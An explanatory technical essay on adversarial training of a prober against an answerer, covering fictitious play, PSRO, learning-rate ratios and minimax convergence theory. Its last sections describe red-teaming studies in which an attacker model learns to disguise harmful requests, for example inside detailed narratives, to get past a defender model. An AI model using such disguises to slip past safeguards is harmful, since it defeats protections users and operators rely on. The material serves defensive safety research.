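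Large-scale training provides some evidence that such a penalty helps. AlphaStar's training penalized agents when their action probabilities differed from those of a policy trained on human games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report that adding the penalty to agents that already started from the human-trained policy raised their Elo, a rating computed from match results, from 1,020 to 1,400. They used the penalty mainly to preserve a wide variety of human strategies, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reduced cycling.

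### Training against past opponents

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player plays the best response to the whole record of its opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. The prober therefore trains against all the saved answerers, picking one at random for each probe. The answerer likewise trains on every past kind of probe, in proportion to how often the prober used it, so it keeps practising subjects that the prober has dropped for now.

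Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these records converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but the players' latest moves need not converge. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players cycle through the three actions forever, and each run of one action lasts one round longer than the run before. After 1,000 rounds, the players repeat an action roughly 45 times before switching. The overall frequencies still approach one third each, because any single run is a shrinking share of the record. Fictitious play's guarantee therefore applies to the average strategy, while a developer who deploys the latest best response gets one pure strategy with all its weaknesses.

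Convergence can also be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, so quadrupling the rounds would at least halve it. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). For every whole number k ≥ 2, Abernethy and colleagues then constructed a game with rate t^(−1/k). Their game for k = 8 has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. These games were built as worst cases, but a prober has far more than 76 possible questions.

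Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games with many equilibria, even a player's average strategy never settles on one equilibrium strategy, though it gets ever closer to the set of them. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but developers can't wait for the average to stop changing as a sign that training is finished.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised fictitious play into policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which works as follows:

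1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Match every saved policy of one player against every saved policy of the other, and record the results in a table.
3. Compute from the table how much weight each saved policy should have.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those weights.
5. Add the new policies to the collection and return to step 2.

The weights in step 3 determine the method. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the endless cycle in the table. If the weights are an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far, the method is double oracle. Double oracle finds an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to try every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

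The forgetful answerer shows the danger of stopping early. Suppose the collection holds only the rows and columns for percentages and leap days. The equilibrium of that smaller game uses the percentages row a third of the time, and the error rate appears to be at most 37%. A prober that discovers letter counts would raise the error rate to 77%. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that responses to an equilibrium may do poorly against opponents the equilibrium never uses. As a compromise, they give every saved policy at least a small probability of being the opponent.

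PSRO also takes a lot of compute. The table for two players with K policies each has K² entries, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. Training against old opponents takes more compute for the prober than for the answerer, because the answerer can practise on old probes from a file, while the prober needs the old answerers running.

AlphaStar provides the best-known large test. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an agent that trains only against itself may forget how to beat earlier versions and end up "chasing its tail". Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training opponents, on one map with one pairing of races:

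| Training opponents | Elo against test agents | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring those that beat the agent | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half favoured past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the latest version produced a strong agent that was prone to forgetting. Training only against past versions prevented much of the forgetting but made the agent much weaker, perhaps because it spent so much time on opponents it could already beat. Splitting training evenly between the two produced the strongest agent and the least forgetting.

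Vinyals and colleagues then added two kinds of specialist to make a league. Main exploiters play only against the current main agents, looking for flaws much as a prober does. League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole collection. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. StarCraft has an unambiguous winner, so an exploiter could not win by fooling a judge.

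### Noisy gradients

The calculations so far assume exact gradients. In training, each gradient is estimated from a limited batch of probes and answers, and the noise in these estimates changes which methods converge. Zheng, Li and So (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that with such noise, the last iterates of plain extragradient and optimistic methods can fail to converge even on bilinear games such as xy.

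With noisy gradients, extragradient updates on xy stay at about the same distance from equilibrium however small the steps are. Suppose each gradient estimate carries independent noise of variance σ². A step of size η removes a share of about η² of the squared distance from equilibrium, while the noise adds about η²σ². Both effects scale with η², so they balance when the squared distance is about σ², whatever the step size.

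Zheng and colleagues add the quadratic penalty from above and apply the same two methods to the new objective. The penalty removes a share of about 2ητ at each step, so the balance is near ησ²/(2τ), which now shrinks as the steps get smaller. They set the penalty's size, τ, to T^(−1/4), where T is the planned number of steps, so that the errors from the penalty and the noise shrink at the same rate. The expected duality gap of the final pair is then at most proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving that bound takes sixteen times as many steps. If the developers don't know T in advance and the strategies have limits, as probabilities do, the rate drops to t^(−1/5).

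*Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, September 2026) removed that loss. Its first method pulls each step back towards the starting point, with a weight that fades over time. It reaches a rate of t^(−1/4) without a planned stopping time, which suits developers who stop when the scores look good enough. A second method reaches t^(−1/2), but it must evaluate the same random sample at two different parameter settings. This is awkward for language models, because their samples are replies generated with the current parameters.

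Convergence can be faster if the game's payoffs fit in a small table. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves that, when players see each other's actions, the gap can shrink roughly as √(d/t), where d is the number of actions. A developer can easily record both models' outputs, but d would be the number of possible texts, so the bound is useless unless the texts fall into a few groups.

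### What neural networks violate

The result of Zheng and colleagues requires a convex-concave objective. For any fixed opponent, the objective must be straight or bowl-shaped for the minimising player and straight or dome-shaped for the maximising player. The game xy meets this condition because it is a straight line in each variable. The rewards generally have many hills and valleys as functions of a neural network's parameters. Gidel and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the condition behind their own convergence proofs, and that an equilibrium pair of parameter settings may not exist.

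*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) examines an intermediate case, where the game is simple in the players' probabilities but the players adjust parameters that determine those probabilities. Gradient descent-ascent can still circle the equilibrium indefinitely. It can also stop away from the equilibrium, at a point where small changes to the parameters no longer change the probability. A language model that is almost certain of one reply is near such a point. It rarely samples the alternatives, so it gets almost no signal to move towards them.

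The noise must also average to zero and have bounded variance. Kim and Alacaoglu relax the second condition by letting the variance grow with the squared distance from the starting point, but nobody has shown that language-model training meets even this weaker condition. Gradient estimates can become very large when a rare reply earns an unusual reward. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each gradient by its recent size, so the model's steps differ from those in the proofs.

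The methods can still help where the theory does not apply. Gidel and colleagues combined them with Adam, without a convergence proof, to train GANs on small photographs. They measured inception score, an automatic rating of image quality and variety. In one setup, adding the look-ahead step raised the score from 6.05 with simultaneous Adam to 6.38. In a second setup, it raised the score from 7.51 to 7.90, and averaging the parameters as well raised it to 8.47. An optimistic version of Adam scored 5.74 in the first setup, worse than simultaneous Adam, but 7.98 in the second, which was better. Developers of a prober and answerer would therefore have to test these methods on their own pair, because neither the proofs nor the image results predict which one will work.

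## Setting how fast each side learns

Letting one side learn faster than the other can also stop the circling. The proofs for this method cover some games that are not convex-concave, but instead of a Nash equilibrium they guarantee only a point that suits a player who commits first and an opponent who responds.

### A weaker target than a Nash equilibrium

Let x stand for the answerer's parameters, y for the prober's, and f(x, y) for a score that the answerer lowers and the prober raises, such as the answerer's expected error rate. A Nash equilibrium in x and y may not exist, even when f is smooth and simple. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y) in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019). The prober can always shift y until the sine is 1, and the answerer can shift x until it is −1, so at least one of them can always gain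 by moving.

They also argue that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for most uses in machine learning, because one player really does go first. When developers train an image classifier to resist tampering, they fix the classifier and an attacker then looks for distortions that fool it. Deploying an answerer has the same order. The answerer is the leader, the prober is the follower, and what matters is the worst error any prober can cause:

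Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y)

If x minimises Φ and y is a best response to x, the pair (x, y) is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which Jin and colleagues also call a global minimax point. One always exists if f is continuous and the parameters stay within fixed bounds. In the sine example, Φ equals 1 for every x, so every x minimises it.

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version. The pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if, for every small enough distance δ and every x and y within δ of x\* and y\*,

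f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y\*

Here h(δ) is some distance that shrinks to zero as δ does. The left inequality means that no small change to the prober raises the error. The right one means that if the answerer changes slightly, the prober can respond with a small change that makes the error at least as high as before. A local Nash equilibrium is stricter, because it requires that no small change to the answerer lowers the error even when the prober stays fixed.

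With one parameter per player, developers could check a point using second derivatives. If both slopes are zero, the point is a local minimax point whenever

f_yy < 0 and f_xx − (f_xy)²/f_yy > 0

The second expression is the curvature of Φ, which accounts for the prober's response. The corresponding test for a Nash equilibrium is f_xx > 0.

The local definition can miss the answerer's best setting. One example is f = 0.2xy − cos y, with both variables bounded. At x = 0 the prober has two equally good attacks, y = π and y = −π. Moving x in either direction strengthens one of them, so x = 0 minimises Φ. But the slope in x is 0.2y, about 0.63 at y = π and −0.63 at y = −π. Gradient steps therefore move the answerer off its best setting if the prober uses one attack at a time, though the two slopes cancel if each training batch contains both attacks equally often.

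### A quadratic game that needs unequal rates

The following game has a local minimax point that training can miss when both sides learn equally fast:

f(x, y) = −ax²/2 + bxy − cy²/2, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5

While y stays at 0, the answerer lowers f by moving x away from 0 in either direction, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But the prober's best response to any x is y = bx/c = 4x. Substituting this gives

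Φ(x) = (b²/c − a)x²/2 = 3.5x²

so x = 0 is the answerer's best choice once the prober responds.

For very small gradient steps, the two players follow these equations, where r is how many times faster the prober learns:

dx/dt = ax − by

dy/dt = r(bx − cy)

A system like this returns to (0, 0) exactly when its determinant, r(b² − ac), is positive and its trace, a − rc, is negative. The determinant is positive for every r because b² = 4 exceeds ac = 0.5. The trace is 1 − 0.5r, so (0, 0) is stable only if r is greater than 2.

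At r = 1, where both sides learn at the same speed, the pair spirals away from (0, 0), and its distance from that point grows by a factor of 2.33 each turn. At r = 4, it spirals inward, and the distance shrinks by the same factor each turn. The term ax pushes the answerer away from (0, 0), while −cy pulls the prober back. The push is twice as strong as the pull at r = 1 but only half as strong at r = 4.

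A ratio of 4 makes the point stable, but the prober still lags well behind its best response, so the pair circles as it converges. The circling stops at about r = 60. At much larger ratios, the prober stays close to its best response, 4x, and the answerer follows roughly dx/dt = −7x, which is gradient descent on Φ.

The answerer doesn't need to predict the prober's reaction for this to work. At the prober's best response, the slope of f in y is zero, so a small reaction by the prober barely changes f. The answerer's ordinary slope at y = 4x is −x + 8x = 7x, which is also the slope of 3.5x². When the prober lags behind its best response, the ordinary slope is off by b times the lag.

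A very large ratio can slow convergence. If the prober already learns as fast as it safely can, developers can raise the ratio only by slowing the answerer. With the prober's rate fixed, the distance from (0, 0) halves about every 5.5 units of time at r = 4, eventually every 3 units at r = 60, and every 58 units at r = 600.

### Lowering both rates is a different change

Real training takes steps of finite size, and steps that are too large can make it unstable at any ratio. The table shows the results of simultaneous gradient steps on the same quadratic game.

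| Answerer's rate | Prober's rate | Ratio | Steps per turn | Distance after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 35 | 4.2 times larger |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 340 | 2.5 times larger |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 17 | 1.4 times larger |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 169 | 2.1 times smaller |

Cutting both rates tenfold without changing the ratio makes each turn take about ten times as many steps, but the pair still drifts away. Raising only the prober's rate also fails, because the steps overshoot. At a ratio of 4, the answerer's rate must be below 1/14 (about 0.07). Of the four runs, only the one with both a higher ratio and small steps reaches the target.

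In a different game, lowering both learning rates may be enough to keep training stable. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) ran noisy gradient steps on f = (1 + x²)(100 − y²). The target point, (0, 0), is a strict local Nash equilibrium, and such points are stable at any ratio of the two rates if the steps are small enough. The run diverged with both rates at 0.01 but converged with both at 0.001. It converged faster with a rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. With those two rates swapped, it also converged, but more slowly.

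Developers can use this difference to diagnose an oscillating run. If the oscillation disappears when they lower both rates, the steps were too large. If it continues but each swing takes proportionally more steps, a poor ratio between the rates is more likely, although the game may also have no stable point nearby. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate fourfold for debate training, which slowed both roles together because a single network played both.

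### What the convergence theorems assume

Heusel and colleagues wanted to stabilise GANs, in which the discriminator follows the generator. They gave each network its own learning rate and proved that the pair converges under five assumptions:

1. The gradients change smoothly with the parameters. This excludes networks built from ReLU units, a common type whose output has a kink.
2. Both rates shrink over time, slowly enough that the players can still travel any distance but fast enough to average out the noise. The leader's rate shrinks faster, so the ratio grows without limit.
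3. The gradient noise averages to zero and has bounded variance.
4. For any fixed leader, the follower settles at a locally stable point, which moves smoothly as the leader changes. If the follower is always at that point, the leader settles too.
5. The parameters stay bounded.

The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption, which takes for granted that the follower succeeds against a fixed opponent. A prober violates this assumption if a small change in the answerer makes the prober switch from one kind of attack to another.

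Heusel and colleagues call the point of convergence a local Nash equilibrium, which is too strong. In the quadratic game, the prober settles at 4x and the answerer then moves to 0, as the fourth assumption requires, but (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. When the players' rewards are exact opposites, "local minimax point" is more accurate. Unlike most of the later results, the theorem also covers players whose rewards are not exact opposites.

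A ratio that grows forever is impractical, because the leader eventually almost stops learning. Jin and colleagues had studied fixed ratios and shown that, as the ratio tends to infinity, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent become exactly the local minimax points, except for degenerate points, where f is flat to second order in some direction of y. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that a finite ratio is enough. Every strict local minimax point is stable above some threshold, and any other nondegenerate stable point becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough.

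One of Fiez and Ratliff's examples has two parameters per player and is also stable only for ratios above 2. Half of it has the same form as the quadratic game above, with a = v and c = v/2 for some positive v. In games of that form the threshold is a/c, so the ratio must be very high if the prober's reward curves very gently near its best response. Jin and colleagues prove that no single ratio works for every game.

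Fiez and Ratliff's local guarantee holds only if training starts close enough to the point and takes small enough steps. Calculating the threshold requires the second derivatives at the point, which developers don't know before training. A penalty on the leader can lower the threshold. For example, adding (τ/2)x² to the quadratic game reduces a from 1 to 1 − τ, so equal learning rates are enough once τ exceeds 0.5. Fiez and Ratliff also found a trade-off between regularisation and the ratio in their experiments with image GANs.

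Training can start anywhere if the follower's problem has enough structure. Suppose that, for every x, f curves downward in y by at least μ in every direction. This is called strong concavity, and it gives the prober exactly one best response. Let ℓ be a bound on how quickly the gradients of f change, and let κ = ℓ/μ, the condition number. The best response can then move up to κ times as far as x does, which is why a high κ calls for a slow leader. Lin, Jin and Jordan analysed two-speed gradient descent-ascent for this case and for ordinary concavity. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *A Homogeneous Second-Order Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Minimax Problems*, give the usual count for methods that use only gradients. Apart from logarithmic factors, they need on the order of

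κ²/ε² steps

to bring the slope of Φ below ε. Halving ε or doubling κ therefore quadruples the number of steps. A neural prober will almost certainly violate strong concavity, because many different parameter settings produce equally effective probes.

### Where the guarantees run out

If f can have hills and valleys in both players' parameters, no known efficient method works for every game. The basic task is to find an approximate stationary point, where neither player can improve noticeably by taking a small step. In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that this is hard when each player's allowed settings depend on the other's. Their result left open the case of an answerer and a prober, whose parameters can be set independently.

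Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled that case in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026) by proving that the task is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. It includes finding Nash equilibria in finite games. An efficient method for the task would solve every problem in the class efficiently.

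Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved a bound that does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) shows that any algorithm that can only query f for its values and gradients needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for moderate accuracy and with unlimited computation between queries. By contrast, ordinary minimisation takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient queries.

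The task remains PPAD-hard even when f is a quadratic polynomial in many variables, each of which appears in at most three terms, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (June 2026). The two-parameter game above is easy only because it is so small. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) adds a hardness result for two dimensions, relative to a smaller class of problems that includes finding where ordinary gradient descent stops.

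These are worst-case results about specially constructed games, so a particular answerer and prober may still settle. But they mean that no learning-rate ratio, schedule or optimizer can be guaranteed to work efficiently in all smooth games. The PPAD results depend on the assumption that PPAD has no efficient algorithm, but the query bound does not. A guarantee requires the game to have some additional property, and the most useful one would be that the prober can reliably find a best response to a fixed answerer.

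The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, expresses this. For the prober it requires a constant C such that, at every x and y,

Φ(x) − f(x, y) ≤ C × (length of the gradient in y)²

The left side is how much more error the prober could cause. If it is large, the gradient must be large too, so gradient steps against a fixed answerer cannot stall at a poor attack. Unlike strong concavity, the condition allows many best responses.

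Even when both players satisfy this condition, learning at equal speeds can fail to converge. Mourrat's *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (February 2026) gives a counterexample. Each player has one parameter between −1 and 1, and both slopes vanish only at (0, 0). Near that point, f is about 0.127x² + xy − 0.127y², and the players spiral inward. Farther out, f is shaped so that the motion conserves a quantity, and the players circle forever in closed loops from a whole region of starting points. The players also loop in a second version, even though f is strongly convex in x.

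The problem goes away if the players start close enough to (0, 0) or if one learns sufficiently faster than the other. Mourrat's proof covers only continuous motion, the limit of infinitely small steps.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, October 2026) extends the negative result to finite steps. Only the prober must satisfy the PL condition, and κ is ℓ/μ with μ = 1/(2C). The ratio stays fixed and the step sizes never increase.

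For any ratio below a certain constant times κ², Ha constructs a game with two answerer parameters and five prober parameters in which training circles and Φ's slope never becomes small, even with exact gradients. Yet Φ in that game is a simple bowl, which the answerer could descend easily if the prober kept up. Ha also cites Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) on such limit cycles and on convergence to sets that contain no point where both players' gradients vanish.

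Ratios far above κ² slow the answerer without removing the damage from noise. A random error in the prober's gradient displaces the prober, which then pushes the answerer off course. In Ha's example, this displacement takes about r/κ² times as long to fade as it took to form. The best fixed ratio is therefore on the order of κ², and the number of steps needed is then on the order of

κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴

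where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The formula leaves out factors that depend on the smoothness of f and the starting point.

Smoothed-AGDA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only about κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With κ = 10, that cuts the noise term by a factor of 100. The method takes alternating steps and pulls the leader towards a running average of its own past parameters. Adding such a pull with strength 1 to the quadratic game makes (0, 0) stable even at equal rates, provided the average moves slowly. The players first settle where x is one eighth of the average, so the average drifts towards zero and the players follow. The pull vanishes once the leader stops moving, so it doesn't change where training settles, as a penalty towards a fixed reference can.

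Ha's lower bound doesn't cover schedules that sometimes raise the step sizes, so such a schedule might do better. Nobody knows κ for a pair of language models. If it were 100, a ratio of κ² would be 10,000.

### Which side should learn faster

If developers want the answerer to withstand the worst probe, the prober should be the faster learner. The answerer's gradient then approximates the slope of Φ, its worst-case error. If the answerer is much faster, training instead approximates

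max over y of [min over x of f(x, y)]

In this version, the prober searches for probes on which even an answerer prepared for them does badly. The resulting answerer is a best response to the current prober and may be weak against others. For example, in the earlier game where the answerer can study only one of two subjects, it would study the prober's current subject and stay weak on the other.

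Heusel and colleagues give a similar reason for making a GAN's discriminator the follower. The discriminator has to learn new patterns before the generator can learn them from it. A generator that changes too fast drives the discriminator into new regions before those patterns have reached the generator.

Schemes that depend on a calibrated predictor, one whose probabilities match how often things happen, need the opposite order, with the prober as leader and the answerer as the faster-learning follower. In Hubinger's market-making proposal, a slow answerer's forecasts would be out of date, so the prober could keep earning rewards for arguments whose effect the answerer should already expect. A fast answerer stays close to the best forecast for the current prober, so the prober has to find new arguments.

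That choice has weaker theoretical support, because the two models' rewards in market making are not opposites. Heusel and colleagues' theorem allows such rewards, but its fourth assumption requires the prober to settle once the answerer always forecasts well. That is doubtful, because Hubinger expects the prober's objective to be quite unstable. If the answerer learns each argument almost at once, the prober may also have hardly any reward to learn from.

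The follower's learning rate is only a rough guide to how fast it learns, whichever side developers choose for that role. Heusel and colleagues tuned separate rates for the two sides of several image GANs and scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better).

| GAN and image set | Discriminator's rate ÷ generator's rate | FID, separate rates | FID, equal rates |
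|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, small photographs | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

For DCGAN, the best setting gave the generator, which was meant to be the slower learner, a rate 10 or 50 times higher than the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues explain that the same rate can disturb the opponent by different amounts, so a generator with a higher rate may still leave the discriminator enough time to adapt. Some of the gains may also come from tuning two rates, which gives more chances to find a good setting than tuning one.

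For language models, the number of updates, the batch size, the scale of the rewards and the optimizer also affect how fast each side learns. Developers can also set the ratio of the two sides' speeds by giving one side more updates than the other, as in a test of prover–estimator debate that used a five-to-one schedule.

### Choosing and testing a ratio

Developers have to measure the ratio for their particular pair of language models, because no theorem gives it. The procedure below assumes that the prober is the follower. For a calibrated predictor, developers would swap the roles in steps 2 to 4 and judge the result in step 5 by forecast accuracy on questions with known answers.

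1. **Choose the follower from the intended guarantee.** For worst-case performance it is the prober, and for calibrated forecasts it is the answerer.

2. **Train the follower alone.** Freeze several answerer checkpoints and train a prober against each until the error it causes levels off. Repeat from different random starts. If the probers get stuck at very different error rates, a higher ratio will not fix the problem, because the follower cannot reliably find a best response even when nothing else moves.

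3. **Compare speeds in practice.** Suppose a prober needs 200 updates to reach its best result against a frozen answerer, and the answerer, at its planned rate, fixes most of the exposed mistakes in 50 updates. The answerer is then about four times too fast just to match the prober, so it should slow down by considerably more than a factor of four.

4. **Try several ratios with the prober's rate fixed.** Ratios of 1, 3, 10 and 30 cover a wide range at modest cost. Include a run that lowers both rates by the same factor, to separate the effect of the ratio from that of smaller steps. Pause each run at intervals, freeze the answerer and give a copy of the prober extra updates. If the copy soon causes many more errors, the prober had fallen behind.

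5. **Compare the answerers on their worst case.** Test each one against newly trained probers, using the same total compute for each run and several random seeds. Training rewards are a poor substitute, because a slow prober makes any answerer look good. Choose the lowest ratio at which the prober keeps up and the worst-case error stops swinging, then check that doubling it brings no further improvement.

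6. **Repeat the pause test later in training.** The required ratio depends on where the players are. In the quadratic game it is a/c, so if the prober's reward becomes half as curved near its best response, the required ratio doubles.

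## Freezing or training the prober, and sharing or separating weights

Freezing the prober, so that its weights don't change during training, saves compute and gives the answerer a fixed target, but the answerer may then learn to handle only the kinds of questions that prober tends to generate. If the prober is trained too, developers must also decide whether to give it its own weights or use one network for both roles.

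Two studies from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning differ on whether the prober and answerer share weights. Both train an attacker (the prober) to rewrite harmful requests so that they get past a defender (the answerer), and innocent requests so that the defender wrongly refuses them. Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, uses one network for both roles, while AdvGame, presented in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses a separate network for each.

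### One network in both roles

Self-RedTeam's defender sees only the rewritten request. Both roles reason in private before they write. The WildGuard classifier then predicts whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

The defender gains r₁ for a harmless reply and loses r₁ for a harmful one. It also gains r₂ for refusing a harmful request or answering an innocent one, and loses r₂ for doing the reverse. The totals are:

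| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender's game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | r₁ + r₂ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | r₁ − r₂ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −r₁ − r₂ |
| Innocent | Harmless answer | r₁ + r₂ |
| Innocent | Refusal | r₁ − r₂ |
| Innocent | Harmful answer | −r₁ + r₂ |

The attacker's game reward is the negative of this. Two further reward terms are not part of the zero-sum game. Each role gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether its reasoning and answer follow the required format. The attacker also gains if WildGuard puts the rewritten request in the same class as the original, and loses if it doesn't. This discourages the attacker from turning innocent requests into harmful ones, which would again let the defender do well by refusing everything.

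Because a single network learns from both roles' rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role. They first subtract the KL penalty from the reward, and then compute

(value − that role's average) ÷ that role's standard deviation

Suppose the defender wins nine games out of ten, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Pooling both roles gives an average of 0, so the attacker's nine failures count as −1 each and its one success as +1. Training on this batch then mostly makes whatever the attacker wrote less likely. With separate averages, each failed attack counts as −0.33 and the successful one as +3, so the network learns mainly from the attack that worked. Liu and colleagues found separate averages critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

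Their theorem about safety at a Nash equilibrium applies to a simpler game, in which an unsafe reply earns −1, a safe reply earns at least 0 and a plain refusal earns 0. The rewards in the table fit that pattern only if r₁ is larger than r₂. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to an innocent request earns 0, the same as a refusal, so the defender gets no extra game reward for refusing.

The format and rewriting terms also break the zero-sum structure. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on which policies each player may use, so the game within those limits is still zero-sum. The guarantee then covers only attackers that stay within the limits, which training enforces only approximately, through penalties.

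### Freezing one side of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues measured how narrow their attacker became against a frozen defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks by main tactic, using a published list of 35 tactics, and did the same for the self-play attacker. Against the frozen defender, 86.3% of attacks used one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

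They summarise the spread as an effective number of tactics. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

effective number = 2^H

On a measure of tactic diversity where four equally common tactics would score 4, the attacker with the frozen opponent scored 1.9 and the self-play attacker scored 4.6. A frozen defender never repairs its weakness, so the attacker can keep earning rewards with the same trick. Even in self-play, five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of the attacks. The attacker with the frozen opponent also kept the original request's intent much less often, so some of its success came from changing the task.

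Liu and colleagues also trained the defender without an attacker, on a fixed set of requests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of harmful requests, and the figures are for disguised requests. Attack success is the percentage of requests that draw a harmful reply, so lower is better. The last column shows the model's win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation.

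| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 8.3 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 4.6 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with ordinary examples | 8.4 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 6.4 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 38.1 |

Self-play cut attack success to about half the defender-only level or less, but both methods made the model much worse at conversation. Liu and colleagues restored that ability by mixing in ordinary replies that the model had written before training. Adding these replies also reduced self-play's advantage, which disappeared on DAN. With the replies included, self-play had a clear advantage in the 3B and 7B Qwen models only on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests.

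The defender-only version apparently trained on undisguised requests. Self-play therefore differed from it in two ways, because its defender saw disguised requests and the attacker that disguised them kept learning. A fairer test of the attacker's learning would include an attacker in both runs and freeze it in one, as the AdvGame experiments do.

### Two networks with different goals

AdvGame's attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender writes two replies to each version that keeps the original meaning. A judge model compares the replies in pairs and picks the one that complies better if the request is innocent, or deflects better if it is harmful. Deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for.

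The simplest goal for the attacker would be the exact opposite of the defender's. But a defender that produces gibberish has neither complied nor deflected, so this rule would pay the attacker for making the defender incoherent. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender unprepared for real attacks. AdvGame instead swaps the two standards:

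| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Make the defender comply |
| Innocent | Comply | Make the defender deflect |

Gibberish does badly by either standard, so the attacker has to make one kind of request look like the other. A version of the request that changes its meaning automatically loses to one that keeps it. The argument for swapping is plausible, but none of AdvGame's experiments changes only this rule.

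The main version of AdvGame trains both models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts. If w is the text the judge preferred and l is the other, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for w over l grows relative to the reference model's. β has the same role as in the KL penalty.

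### Why a unique equilibrium is not a training guarantee

The proof that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium starts with the defender. For any given prompt, the policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty is

best probability of a reply ∝ π_ref(reply) × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The formula doesn't depend on how often the attacker writes the prompt, so the defender has the same best policy against every attacker. Once the defender uses that policy, the attacker's problem has the same form and also has a single solution, so these two policies are the only equilibrium.

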